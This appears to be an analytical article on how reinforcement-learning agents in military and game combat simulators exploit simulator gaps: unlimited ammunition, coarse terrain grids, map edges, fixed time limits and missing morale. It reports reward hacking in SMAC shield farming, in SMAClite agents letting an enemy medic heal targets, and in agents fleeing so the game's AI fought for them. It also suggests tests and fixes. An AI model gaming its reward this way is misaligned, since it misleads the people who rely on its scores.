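The rules themselves may be partly at fault. Vinyard describes a 1994 article by an analyst named Cooper, who found that the erratic results disappeared from Dewar's model when commanders counted their reserves before deciding to withdraw. The same change works in the invented battle, where Blue then wins with every starting force from 30 to 99. It also makes the model more realistic, since a real commander would probably not retreat minutes before 100 fresh units arrived. But small events can also decide real battles, and Vinyard reports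 that Dewar and colleagues cautioned that the model's chaos may or may not reflect the battlefield's. Removing every jump could therefore make a simulator too orderly.

### Where to add randomness

Another repair is to make some of the rules random, so that no starting force gets a lucky result every time. Analysts argued about this for years. According to Vinyard, Louer recommended random decision thresholds after dealing with the problem in an Army model in 1971. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar answered with a case in which random thresholds made the results more erratic. Cooper objected that other rules in their example had prevented the random thresholds from taking effect.

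Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, concluded that where randomness is added and how much is added can both make a substantial difference. The invented battle shows why it matters where randomness is added. If Blue's withdrawal threshold varies by up to 5 percent either way, from 23.75 to 26.25 units, Blue still always wins with 50 units and always loses with 51, because neither battle comes close enough to the threshold for the change to affect the outcome.

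If the ratio at which Blue calls its reserve varies by 5 percent instead, from 1.9 to 2.1, Blue wins 50 percent of the time with 50 units and 30 percent with 51. The extra unit still lowers Blue's chances, but the jump shrinks from 100 percentage points to 20. This change does not affect the jump between 53 and 54 units, which depends on the withdrawal threshold. Making that threshold random reduces the jump, with Blue winning 30 percent of the time with 53 units and 71 percent with 54.

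The amount of variation also matters. If the calling ratio varied by only 1 percent, Blue would still win half the time with 50 units but never with 51.

Vinyard tested the idea on Dewar's model by making different combinations of its parameters random. Each test ran 69,451 pairs of starting forces 1,000 times each. Random attrition rates helped most, reducing Vinyard's measure of erratic behavior by four orders of magnitude on average, perhaps because a change in the rate of loss shifts the timing of every later decision. Some other combinations increased the measure by two orders of magnitude.

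Well-placed randomness would make a guaranteed victory at the edge of a jump uncertain, so training would favor plans with more margin. It would not correct a bad rule, however. In the invented battle, Blue still withdraws just before its reserve arrives when the calling ratio is random, though less predictably.

### What new seeds can catch

Researchers can catch the simplest fault by testing a trained agent on seeds it has never seen. The assault that works with only one list of random numbers will fail on a new seed 95 percent of the time, so a few test battles are enough to expose it.

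For the other faults, it depends on what the seed controls:

| What the agent relies on | Do new seeds catch it? | More direct test |
|---|---|---|
| One list of random numbers | yes | none needed |
| Fixed teams and starting positions | only if the seed changes them | new teams and positions |
| A scripted enemy | no, unless the seed selects a different script | opponents absent from training |
| A jump in a deterministic model | no, because the model draws no random numbers | small changes to forces, timings and thresholds |
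| A jump in a stochastic model | only if the draws affect the decision behind the jump | the same small changes |

In SMAC, a new seed doesn't change the teams or starting positions, so it would do little to reveal that an agent has memorized a sequence of actions. In SMACv2, a new seed changes both, which is why agents that receive no observations fail there. The enemy's plan doesn't change with the seed in either version.

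Small changes to the battle are the better test for jumps, but only if they affect the rule that causes the jump. In the invented battle, a tester who varied only the withdrawal threshold by 5 percent would see Blue win every time with 50 units and conclude that the plan was safe. Changing the starting force by one unit would reveal the jump.

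## Supplies that never run out or arrive at once

If a simulator never counts ammunition, testing a plan with different seeds or starting forces can't reveal that the plan would run out. Simulators can treat ammunition, fuel, repairs and replacements in roughly four ways, and each leaves a different fidelity gap.

The simplest way to make supplies unlimited is not to track them. SMAC tracks a unit's health, its shield and the delay before its next attack, but not ammunition, so a marine can shoot until the battle ends. The gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials had no ammunition limit either. Repair may also use no supplies. In one battle in Farama's MAgent2 collection, two teams of 81 agents fight, and each agent has 10 hit points. An attack removes 2, and the agent automatically recovers 0.1 every turn.

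A second design counts supplies but starts each unit with more than it could use. The agent may see its ammunition fall, but it never has to act on that. In a third, a unit refills as soon as it touches a depot. This gives the agent a reason to return, but if the depot never empties, the agent can still fire as much as it likes nearby. The most realistic design delivers supplies after a delay, in vehicles that the enemy can attack.

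### What a delivery delay changes

With a time step of one day, the last design follows this equation:

stock tomorrow = stock today − use + what was sent L days ago

If the delivery delay is zero, headquarters can replace supplies on the day a unit uses them. The unit's stock never falls, so an agent has no reason to forecast its needs or keep a reserve.

Suppose a battalion uses 10 metric tons of supplies a day and receives 10, until an attack doubles its use to 20. If shipments take three days to arrive and headquarters doubles them on the first day of the attack, the larger loads arrive on the fourth. The stock falls by 10 tons on each of the first three days, so the battalion needs 30 tons in reserve. In general, the reserve has to equal the delay in days times the increase in daily use. Headquarters could instead send more three days before the attack, but then it has to commit to the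 attack earlier. An agent trained with no delay doesn't learn to keep a reserve or to ship early.

A delay also leaves supplies on the road. If headquarters sends 20 tons a day and the trip takes three days, 60 tons are in transit at any time. If the enemy destroys a fifth of each load, headquarters has to send 25 tons for 20 to arrive. Trucks lost on the way also can't make later deliveries. If 4 percent of the trucks fail to return from each round trip and nobody replaces them, half the fleet is gone after 17 trips.

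### One battery firing for a day

Artillery shows how much a simulator can leave out by not counting ammunition. The figures here are assumed round numbers. A battery has six guns, each gun fires one shell a minute all day, a shell with its propellant and packaging weighs 50 kg, and a truck carries 10 tons:

- Shells: 6 × 60 × 24 = 8,640
- Weight: 8,640 × 50 kg = 432 tons
- Truckloads: 432 ÷ 10 = 43.2, so 44 trips

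If each truck can make two round trips a day, this one battery needs 22 trucks, and people to load and unload thousands of shells. Real crews and gun barrels would probably wear out before firing that much. But even a battery that fires for only four hours a day needs 72 tons of ammunition a day, or eight truckloads. In a simulator that doesn't count ammunition, the agent can keep firing without any trucks or people to supply it.

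### Constant fire, long advances and empty roads

Suppose each shell fired at a suspected position has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying a vehicle. Firing 8,600 shells over a day would destroy 8.6 vehicles on average. If shells are unlimited and using them isn't penalized, the agent should keep firing unless the guns have a better target or firing reveals their position.

If trucks can bring only 600 shells a day, the same tactic destroys 0.6 vehicles a day. If the agent saves those shells for targets that scouts have located, and each shell then has a 2 percent chance of destroying a vehicle, it destroys 12. Limited ammunition therefore makes scouting more valuable, and an agent with unlimited shells has less reason to learn to scout.

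Free fuel similarly removes the limit on how far a force can advance. Imagine a fleet of 20 trucks, each carrying 10 tons and driving 300 km a day. Ignoring loading time, it can deliver:

tons per day = 20 × 10 × 300 ÷ (2 × distance in km)

A force that needs 300 tons of supplies a day can operate up to 100 km from its depot. At 150 km it receives only 200 tons a day, so it has to slow down, use less or find more trucks. An agent whose simulated force never needs fuel has no reason to stop at 100 km, and it may win by reaching a distant objective before the enemy can prepare.

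Delivery delays matter much less in a short battle. Vehicles carry some fuel and ammunition, and if the fighting ends before the first delivery could arrive, the delay doesn't affect the result. But the starting load can still run out.

When supplies need no trucks, the agent has no supply line of its own to guard and no enemy line to attack. A real commander with ten companies might have to keep two behind the front to guard the supply road. An agent can send all ten forward, which under Lanchester's square law makes its front-line force (10 ÷ 8)² ≈ 1.56 times as strong. In a real war, the enemy could cut the undefended road.

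Adding supply trucks to the simulator may not be enough to teach an agent to raid them. If the enemy has a day's ammunition in stock, a raid doesn't affect the fighting until a day later. With one step per minute and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,440 steps away is discounted to less than a millionth of its value. With one step per hour, the same reward is 24 steps away and keeps 79 percent of its value. A training setting could therefore lead the agent to ignore supply lines, even in a simulator that models them well.

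### How SMAC agents profited from enemy shields

The strategies above are inferred from arithmetic, but researchers have reported agents exploiting free repair. In SMAC, Zealots and Stalkers have shields that an attacker must deplete before it can damage their health. Samvelyan and colleagues write that these shields can regenerate if the unit takes no new damage. The reward counted damage to shields as well as to health. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents repeatedly passed up chances to finish off such units, letting their shields recover and then shooting them down again.

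The reward formula shows why this was attractive. As Michalski and colleagues describe it, each point of damage counts as 1, each kill adds 10 and victory adds 200. The program then scales the total so that a battle without any recovery pays at most 20. A Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). When three Stalkers fight five Zealots, the unscaled maximum is:

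5 × 150 + 5 × 10 + 200 = 1,000

Each point of damage therefore earns a reward of 0.02. Shooting down a full shield earns 1, and winning the battle earns a bonus of 4. If all five shields recover once and the agents shoot them down again, the agents earn an extra reward of 5, which is more than the bonus for winning.

SMAC counts running out of time as a defeat, but the agents can collect the rewards for both repeated shield damage and winning if they kill the Zealots before then. They can even score more by never winning. Leaving one Zealot alive with its health intact forfeits 6.2 points: 2 for damage, 0.2 for the kill and 4 for the victory. Shooting down its shield seven extra times earns 7 points, ignoring the discount on later rewards.

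*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports what appears to be the same exploit in this battle. After brief training, the agents won almost every time, but later their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. This battle was the only one of SMAC's 14 that the paper's training method failed to master.

The exploit was also close to the intended tactic. The Stalkers have to kite the Zealots for at least 100 steps to win, and shields can recover while they run away. The agents may only have had to run a little longer than winning required.

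The exploit needs unlimited ammunition as well as unlimited shield repair. A Stalker's shot removes 13 points of a Zealot's shield or 12 of its health, so removing the shield takes four hits and killing the Zealot takes nine more. Killing all five takes 65 hits if no shield recovers. If the Stalkers had only 80 shots between them, they could remove three extra shields and still win, but removing more would risk the victory. Letting each shield recover only once would also help, by capping the extra reward at 5 points.

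### Paying for damage without paying for recovery

Michalski and colleagues saw a similar exploit in SMAClite, their copy of SMAC. In one battle, each side has marines, marauders and a medical aircraft that heals its teammates. The trained agents left the enemy's medical aircraft until last and stopped shooting at damaged units so that it could heal them, which gave the agents more damage to inflict. Their average score was 24.63, above the nominal maximum of 20.

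The same agents scored only 6.70 in the original SMAC. Five of the six teams that the researchers moved there also scored lower than in SMAClite, so the healing exploit alone can't explain the drop. The two programs may also calculate the reward differently. Michalski and colleagues say that SMAC subtracts an enemy's new health from its old health, so the agents get a negative reward when an enemy regains health. According to *UneVEn* (2020), SMAC then takes the absolute value of the total, which makes a negative reward positive.

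The table shows what each rule would pay for one full cycle of a Zealot's shield, if nothing else happens in the meantime.

| Rule | Shield recovers | Agents shoot it down | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for damage only, as in SMAClite | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Pay for damage and subtract recovery | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Take the absolute value of the change | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The shield exploit would earn no reward under the second rule, so the recorded behavior fits the first or third rule better. The accounts may also describe different versions of SMAC, since its designers patched the exploit. Agents then found another exploit at the edge of the map.

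Subtracting recovery works because the rewards for successive changes in an enemy's health and shield, h, cancel out:

(h₀ − h₁) + (h₁ − h₂) + … + (hₜ₋₁ − hₜ) = h₀ − hₜ

Without discounting, the total depends only on where h starts and ends, however often it recovers in between. But agents lose reward for healing they may be unable to prevent, and Michalski and colleagues suspect this confuses the agents during training. *UneVEn* offers some evidence that subtraction is workable. With the absolute value removed, two standard training methods performed about the same on most SMAC maps and better on some. However, the paper did not check specifically for the shield exploit.

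Another fix is to reward only kills, since a dead unit can't recover. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) tests such a reward on SMAX, a newer SMAC-based benchmark whose default reward still includes damage. Those experiments compare how well agents learn from different rewards and do not test a fix for the shield exploit. Rewarding only victory would also remove the incentive, but *Off-Policy Correction* calls learning from wins and losses alone prohibitively hard in most SMAC battles.

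A small time penalty can also discourage this kind of farming. In the MAgent2 battle, an agent receives a reward of 0.2 for hitting an enemy, a penalty of 0.1 for each attack and a penalty of 0.005 for each turn. An enemy takes 20 turns to recover from one hit, and the penalties for those turns total 0.1, which cancels the net reward for hitting it again. An agent that rotates among several wounded enemies could still make a net gain, because the penalty for each turn is the same however many enemies are recovering. This is an inference from the default settings, and it ignores the risk that the enemies shoot back.

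### The missing supply terms in OpSim's reward

OpSim can rank Blue's plans by ammunition and fuel use, among other criteria. The TigerClaw agent that Goecks and colleagues trained in OpSim observed how much of each its units used, but its reward had no term for either. Two plans with the same damage, losses and progress toward the goal earned the same reward, even if one fired ten times as many shells.

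The agent would still have had a reason to save ammunition if running out could lead to fewer kills or more lost units later in the same battle. Goecks and colleagues do not say whether that could happen. Nothing after the final step affects the score, so a brigade that ends the battle with empty fuel tanks does as well as one that is ready to continue. This might be acceptable if fresh troops take over, but not if the enemy counterattacks.

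The comparison with OpSim's rule-based commander covered casualties but not supplies. The learning agent may have used more ammunition to reduce its losses, or it may have used less because it kept its weaker companies out of the fighting.

*Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022) describes a later OpSim agent that received 37 observations for each of its 13 units and chose from 14 movement and firing actions. The paper describes none of these actions as a way to request supplies. The reward again depended on losses and goal positions, and units without a goal lost reward for moving. If the force had included supply trucks without goals, this rule would have discouraged them from driving to the front.

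After about 950,000 simulated battles, the agent had learned to attack first with Apache helicopters, then with tanks supported by artillery. One tank company took a northern route to avoid detection and reach Red's artillery early. In 10 test runs, Blue destroyed the whole Red force and lost less than 20 percent of its scouts and one of its tank units.

This plan could depend on helicopters that don't have to leave to refuel and rearm. An hour away from the fighting might matter in a five-hour battle, though a delivery delay of several days would make no difference. Park and colleagues did not test this, and they left maintaining supplies as a goal for future work. Constant fire at suspected positions was less of a concern because the program didn't let a unit fire until the unit had detected a target well enough.

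Neither OpSim study traces a learned strategy to free supply, so the claim that agents exploit free fuel and ammunition is still an inference. A direct test would halve the ammunition of both the learning agent and the rule-based commander, or make helicopters leave for an hour after emptying their weapons, and check whether the agent kept its lead.

Researchers could also subtract a penalty from the reward for each shell fired, but this has a different effect from limiting the supply. If the agent earns 1 point for destroying an enemy and loses 0.001 for each shell, it should fire whenever the chance of a kill exceeds 0.1 percent, whether it has 600 shells left or six. If the supply is limited and no delivery is on the way, the agent should save its last six shells for a much better target.

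## Terrain, movement and the edge of the map

A simulator that tracks fuel precisely can still let fuel trucks drive through a swamp. Most programs lay a grid over the map and reduce the ground in each cell to a few numbers. *Aggregated Combat Models* (Caldwell, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical resolution of 100 meters for battles between task forces, and cells of 1 to 20 km for larger wars. These programs either omit a feature smaller than a cell or treat it as filling the whole cell.

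### Speed tables and mud

According to Caldwell and colleagues, all large-scale models look up a unit's speed in some form of user-supplied table. FOURCE, a model of division-sized battles, multiplies a unit's basic speed by factors for hills and vegetation, roads, enemy fire and the balance of forces. ATLAS, a model of a whole theater of war, has only six kinds of ground.

Three older models, ATLAS, IDAGAM and CEM, have essentially no weather. VECTOR-2 lets the user choose one of four ground conditions, such as mud or snow, for each sector and hour. But these conditions are only row numbers in a table, so mud slows a unit only if the user has entered lower speeds for mud.

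Suppose a unit can drive 20 km by road at 40 km/h or 9 km across fields, where a terrain factor of 0.6 cuts its speed to 24 km/h. The fields take 22.5 minutes and the road takes 30, so an agent trained on dry ground will always choose the fields. If rain lowers the factor to 0.2, the fields take 67.5 minutes. If it rains one day in four, the fields take 33.75 minutes on average, so always taking the road is faster than always taking the fields. An agent that checks the weather before choosing can average about 24 minutes, but an agent trained without rain has no reason to learn to check.

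The table also gives the last vehicle in a column the same speed as the first, although the first may have rutted the field. Tolk describes a common shortcut for formations in which the program calculates the movement of one reference vehicle, often the leader, and the others follow. If the leader is a tank, the trucks behind it could cross ground that would stop them on their own.

### Choosing the size of a cell

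In the Joint Theater Level Simulation (JTLS), cell size determines how far a road's effect extends. *Hex Size In JTLS* (Roland, Wisthoff and Kelleher, 2002) explains that each hexagon has a single elevation, and that any unit moving through a hexagon with a road gets the benefit of the road. With hexagons 7.5 km across, a narrow road speeds up movement over a strip 7.5 km wide. An agent could keep its tanks far from the road, where an ambush is less likely, and still move them at road speed.

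Smaller hexagons would narrow the strip but create another problem. In the version Roland and colleagues describe, a unit must stop and fight when it enters a hexagon next to an enemy. But the program places each unit only in the hexagon that contains its center. If hexagons are 2 km across and an enemy force extends 5 km from its center, an agent can pass 4 km from that center, through the enemy's positions, without a fight. JTLS's developers generally considered hexagons larger than 5 km acceptable.

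Coarse grids are attractive for training because they run fast. Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation* describes an experiment in which an infantry unit had to navigate a maze of buildings and fences in JCATS, a simulator from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The maze measured 2,100 units on each side. The researchers first built a 20-by-20 grid with barriers in roughly the same places, which ran 300 times faster. Each cell represented a square 105 units wide, so any narrower gap between two fences had to be either widened to a full cell or closed.

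The researchers used the grid only to choose the reward and other settings, then trained the agent in JCATS itself. After an hour on 256 copies of JCATS, the agent was heading in roughly the right direction. After 10 days, its policy included finer adjustments for particular obstacles, which an agent trained only on the grid could not have learned.

### Sight lines between sampled points

To check whether one unit can see another, a program can draw a straight line between them and compare it with the ground at regular intervals. If the observer's eye is at height h₁, the top of the target is at h₂ and they are a distance D apart, the line's height at distance x from the observer is:

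h₁ + (h₂ − h₁) × x ÷ D

The view is blocked if the ground is higher than the line of sight at any point the program checks. Suppose an observer 10 meters above a plain looks at a vehicle 2 meters tall and 1,000 meters away. A bank 3 meters high runs across the plain between 930 and 970 meters from the observer. At 950 meters the line of sight is only 2.4 meters up, so the bank hides the vehicle. But a program that checks every 100 meters would miss the bank and treat the view as clear. An agent commanding the attackers would gain nothing by using the bank as cover, and one commanding the defenders would learn to rely on shots that a real bank would stop.

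Sampling can also let one side see the other without being seen. Suppose two tanks are 950 meters apart, with a narrow bank 50 meters in front of the second that is high enough to block the view both ways. If the program checks the terrain every 100 meters, starting from the tank that is looking, the first tank's ninth check lands on the bank and its view is blocked. The second tank's checks start at 100 meters, beyond the bank, so it sees the first and can shoot without being shot at. An agent could learn to park exactly 50 meters behind banks. Checking the same points in both directions would remove this advantage, though both tanks could still see through banks that fall between the points.

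Some programs calculate in advance which cells can be seen from which, which Tolk notes saves computing time. But a single precomputed visibility map can't account for smoke or for trees losing their leaves. Large-scale models often skip line-of-sight checks. COSAGE, a division-level model, has no map. When a small battle starts or a unit moves, it draws a type of terrain at random, and each type has its own probability of a clear view. An agent in such a model can't exploit a particular hill or learn to use one.

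These sight-line exploits are inferences from the geometry. A sensor's detection range with a clear view of the target is a separate calculation.

### A column at a single bridge

Many simulators let any number of units stand in the same cell, which removes traffic jams. In an example with invented numbers, 120 vehicles reach a bridge that holds one at a time, and each takes 30 seconds to cross. A second, identical bridge is an 18-minute drive away. The table shows when the last vehicle gets across.

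| Plan | Vehicles can share a cell | Vehicles must queue |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 use the near bridge | 0.5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 78 use the near bridge, 42 the far one | 18.5 minutes | 39 minutes |

If the simulator lets vehicles share a cell, they all cross the near bridge together in 30 seconds, and using the second bridge only wastes time. If they have to queue, using both bridges saves 21 minutes. Sending everyone over the near bridge is therefore a good strategy only in the simulator.

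The queue also changes the fight on the far bank. If 40 enemy vehicles of equal quality arrive after 20 minutes, the column that shared a cell meets them with all 120 of its vehicles and, under Lanchester's square law, wins with about 113 left. The column that had to queue has only 40 vehicles across. The other 80 are waiting in a line that is 4 km long, at 50 meters per vehicle, and an easy target for artillery.

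In the environment in *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), each tile uses up some of a unit's movement, but all units can stack on the same tile. The combat rule also favors stacking, because the group with the lower combined strength loses its strongest unit and the other group loses nothing. On neutral ground, a stack of six equal units could destroy a stack of five without a loss. The game also awards points for holding certain tiles, so an agent that keeps its units in a single stack may have to give up points elsewhere.

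A simulator can limit traffic over a bridge without tracking every vehicle. Caldwell and colleagues describe models that represent roads as a network in which each link has a limited transport capacity. With a limit of 120 vehicles an hour, a column of 120 would take an hour to cross the bridge. This kind of model would still miss some delays, such as when a tank breaks down on the bridge and blocks everyone behind it for 15 minutes.

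### Armor on impassable ground

A program can keep vehicles off impassable ground by storing a list of passable cells and rejecting any move to a cell that isn't on it. In the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw, the wadi is meant to be impassable except at its crossing points. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) describes two viable crossings, while *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes four, perhaps because the map changed between versions.

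In the clearest documented terrain exploit in a military scenario, the early agent drove armor over impassable terrain. Goecks and colleagues describe this in one sentence as a simulator deficiency, but they don't identify the simulator, the terrain or the fix. If the terrain was the wadi, the reward would explain why the agent crossed it, since Blue earned 10 points for getting across. Armor that could cross anywhere would also avoid the few places where Red could wait for it.

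Several ordinary programming mistakes could let a tank cross impassable terrain. Someone may have marked a cell as passable by accident, the program may have used the aircraft's list of passable terrain for tanks, or it may have checked only where each move ended. A tank driving at 40 km/h covers 111 meters in 10 seconds, so with 10-second steps it could cross a wadi 60 meters wide without ending a move inside it.

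Goecks and colleagues write that people often miss such exploits during training and discover them only by carefully examining the trained agent's behavior. The score can rise whether the agent has found a better plan or a flaw in the map. They therefore consider visualization tools essential for checking whether an agent has learned something unintended.

They also conclude that reinforcement learning can help to strengthen simulators and detect faults in them. A human player who knows that the wadi is impassable may never order a tank into it, but a learning agent will try the move at random and repeat it if it earns points.

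However, faults that work against the agent stay hidden. If the map wrongly closed a usable ford, the agent would cross somewhere else. Finding the faults it does exploit still requires someone to watch its replays and know which ground should be closed. Testing the agent on a second map would help if the fault was in the first map's list of cells, but a fault in the movement rule would carry over, and the agent might do just as well there.

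### Letting the game's AI fight the battle

In SMAC, agents gained an advantage by leaving the area where they could control their units. Jakob Foerster, one of SMAC's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that this happened in the first experiments without reward shaping (extra points for intermediate steps such as damaging an enemy). Rewards were rising, and the developers thought their agents were learning to win small battles.

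In StarCraft II, teams of agents learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control." The game's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent," then took over the units and fought for them. The teams received the reward even though their agents had learned only where to run.

The developers wanted victories and the team was winning, so the reward was not obviously wrong. Running past a boundary takes far less coordination than fighting, which the agents would have had to learn from wins and losses alone. The exploit may have been the first reliable way to win that they found, though Foerster's account doesn't include their win rate.

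The developers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene, which removed any benefit from leaving the area. They could instead have penalized agents for leaving, but the penalty would have had to outweigh the benefit. If a win is worth 1 point and leaving raises the chance of winning from 10 to 70 percent, an agent that leaves still gains 0.1 points on average after a penalty of 0.5.

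Samvelyan and colleagues also disabled automatic return fire for the learning side. Idle units in StarCraft II normally shoot back when attacked, so SMAC gives that side modified copies that do nothing without an order. Otherwise agents could earn some reward by standing still and letting their units defend themselves.

### Safety at the border

Agents can also exploit the lack of a boundary. Dharna and colleagues retell a hide-and-seek experiment whose first arena had no edges. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added a penalty for going too far outside it. Hiders later learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle to force them through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

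A combat simulator's border protects units because nobody can attack from beyond it. On a square grid where units attack neighboring cells, including diagonal ones, a unit can be attacked from eight cells in the middle of the map, five at the edge and three in a corner. If each attacker removes 1 health point per turn, a surrounded unit with 24 points lasts three turns in the middle, five at the edge and eight in the corner. Long-range weapons weaken this protection because more attackers can fire from the open directions. A coast or a cliff can protect a real force similarly, so using the border for protection is an exploit only where the real ground continues past the edge of the map.

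The closest recorded case comes from *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which teams of agents fought individually stronger enemies on a grid. Early in training, agents using two standard methods gathered in a corner to avoid attack, but the enemies could easily reach those on the outside of the group. Both methods ended up with passive policies that earned much less reward than the paper's own method, whose agents learned to surround single enemies. Gathering in the corner was therefore a poor strategy rather than a winning exploit.

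Simulators can also have borders inside the map. ATLAS divides the front into sectors and calculates the fighting in each one separately, with no penalty for an exposed flank. A force could advance 100 km in one sector while its neighbors stayed put, leaving 100 km of undefended flank on each side. An agent would therefore have a strong incentive to concentrate its troops in one such advance. IDAGAM, which uses a similar layout, makes a defender withdraw if its flanks become too exposed, but preventing this exploit would require a similar rule for attackers.

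Real airspace has no walls, so simulator designers have to decide what happens when an aircraft reaches the edge of the map. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (2023), an aircraft that touches the boundary is destroyed. An agent could win by chasing an opponent into the boundary, even though a real opponent would keep flying past that point.

The reward in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 5 points for leaving the map and 2 for being shot down by an opponent. The designers chose the larger penalty so that an agent that destroyed two opponents and then crossed the boundary would still lose points overall. But an agent trapped against the edge would lose fewer points by being shot down than by leaving the map. Both air-combat exploits are inferred from the rules.

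### Battles that stop on time

Simulated battles are also limited in time. Atlatl games, for example, have a length fixed in advance (*Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, 2025). An agent can make attacks whose harmful consequences would come after the last turn, just as a brigade in OpSim can end a battle with empty fuel tanks without lowering its score.

Suppose a company has a 60 percent chance of taking a town that is worth 10 points if Blue holds it at the end. The attack exhausts the company, and an hour later the enemy counterattacks and destroys it, which loses Blue 10 points. The enemy also retakes the town if Blue had captured it. Attacking therefore gains 6 points on average if the battle ends before the counterattack, but loses 10 if the battle continues. An agent that knows how much time is left will hold back all day and attack in the last hour.

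Atlatl awards points for holding towns in every phase, which reduces this incentive. A town taken in the last phase earns only one phase's points, but taking it is still worthwhile if the attacker loses nothing before the game stops.

A time limit can also encourage the losing side to gamble. SMAC counts running out of time as a defeat, so if only victory is rewarded, a team with a few steps left should launch an all-out attack even if it has only a 5 percent chance of success. A real commander could break off the fight and save the force for the next day. Where the time limit favors the defender, a defending agent can run away until the battle ends.

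Designers can remove the predictable last hour by ending battles at random. If the town battle has a 1 in 480 chance of ending each minute, it lasts eight hours on average, but it has only about a 12 percent chance of ending within the hour before the counterattack. The attack then loses about 8 points on average, no matter when the agent makes it. But some battles will end in minutes and others will last for days. Designers can instead keep the fixed time limit and subtract points for units that are exhausted or exposed at the end, but they then have to decide how many points to subtract for each weakness.

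The last-minute attack and the losing side's gamble are inferred from scoring rules, not from recorded behavior. Researchers could test for them by extending a trained agent's battles by an hour, without revealing the extension in its inputs, and checking whether it still holds the towns it took just before the original deadline.

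## Soldiers who never break

An agent benefits from attacking a town in the last hour of a battle only if its exhausted soldiers attack whenever ordered. Real soldiers under fire take cover and stop shooting, an effect called suppression. After days without sleep, they aim badly and react slowly. A company that has lost its officers may scatter, and one that finds the enemy behind it may surrender even though most of its soldiers are unhurt.

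Many simulators leave all of this out. In SMAC, a marine with one point of health left shoots as fast as one at full health. The Army Research Institute's *Human Factors Representations for Combat Models*, a review of nine older simulations including FOURCE and VECTOR-2, states that the US Army's simulations of combined-arms combat did not explicitly represent human factors, because too little was known about how behavior affects battle. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) reports a similar complaint by the military analyst Stephen Biddle that combat modelers tend to hold skill, morale and leadership constant, or omit them because they believe nobody can measure their effects.

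In a simulator that doesn't model suppression, fire that hits nobody has no effect. Suppose three attackers face three defenders of equal quality, and a distant machine gun halves the defenders' rate of fire without hitting any of them. Under Lanchester's equations for aimed fire, the attackers win with about 2.1 of their soldiers left, instead of drawing. Without suppression the fight is still a draw, so an agent has no reason to learn covering fire.

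If surrounded troops never surrender, an agent also gains little from encircling them beyond better firing positions. Davis and colleagues contrast models in which both sides fight "to the bitter end" with real campaigns, where one side may lose because the enemy has outmaneuvered it or its units have stopped working together.

### Breakpoints, suppression and tiredness as rules

The most common way to add morale is a breakpoint, the level of loss at which a unit stops attacking, withdraws or surrenders. In C-WAM, a US Army wargame, a ground unit below 50 percent strength can only defend, and the game removes it below 30 percent, according to the Dupuy Institute's *C-WAM 4 (Breakpoints)* (2018).

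A simulator can also draw the breakpoint at random. *Decision in Battle* (Helmbold, 1971), a RAND study, describes programs that use a break curve, which gives the probability that a force will have quit by the time it has lost a given share of its people. The program draws a breakpoint for each side from this curve before the battle, and the first side to reach its breakpoint loses. *Analysis of unit breakpoints in land combat* (Adkins, 1975) instead treats withdrawal as a commander's rational decision. A learning agent can make that decision itself, but in a simulator without breakpoints, its units never retreat against orders.

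Suppression can be a temporary state in which a unit can't shoot. US Army doctrine counts an enemy unit as suppressed after it loses 3 percent of its people or equipment, neutralized after 10 percent and destroyed after 30 percent. Woodford (2018) reports in *Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine* that the source of these figures is unknown. A rule based on losses also doesn't count soldiers as suppressed when they take cover from bullets that hit nobody.

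An agent could also learn to exploit a rule based on incoming fire. Suppose any burst suppresses a squad for 60 seconds, and a machine gun needs 10 seconds to fire a burst and switch targets. One gun could then keep six squads suppressed indefinitely by rotating among them, even though the effect on real soldiers would probably depend on how much fire they were under.

Combat models usually represent tiredness as a factor that lowers a unit's performance. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017) reprints rules that the military historian Trevor Dupuy published in 1979. A fresh division has a factor of 1.0, loses 0.05 for each consecutive day of normal combat and regains 0.1 for each day in reserve. Five days of normal combat followed by two days in reserve therefore leave it at 0.95.

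The factor never falls below 0.5, so fighting beyond ten days doesn't tire the division further. An agent could leave it at the front indefinitely and rest the others. The reinforcement rule is even easier to exploit, because a tired unit takes on the factor of any fresher unit at least half its size that joins it. Suppose a fresh brigade with a strength of 50 joins a division with a strength of 100 and a factor of 0.5. Their total effective strength is 50 + 50 = 100 before they combine and 150 afterwards. Dupuy offered the rules as a rough approximation, and these exploits are inferences from them, not recorded behavior.

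### A rear guard of 20 against 100

In an example with invented numbers, 20 Blue units hold a mountain pass against 100 Red units while the rest of Blue's army gets away. All the units are of equal quality, and each destroys one opponent every ten hours on average. With D defenders, A attackers and time t in hours, the equations for aimed fire are:

dD/dt = −0.1A

dA/dt = −0.1D

Adding them shows that the total number of units shrinks at a steady rate, so A + D = 120 × e^(−0.1t). The square law also keeps A² − D² at 100² − 20² = 9,600. Together these give the time at which any number of defenders is left:

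- If the defenders fight to the last, D = 0 and A = √9,600 = 97.98. Then t = 10 × ln(120 ÷ 97.98) = 2.03 hours, or 122 minutes.
- If they break at 30 percent losses, D = 14 and A = √(9,600 + 196) = 98.97. Then t = 10 × ln(120 ÷ 112.97) = 0.60 hours, or 36 minutes.

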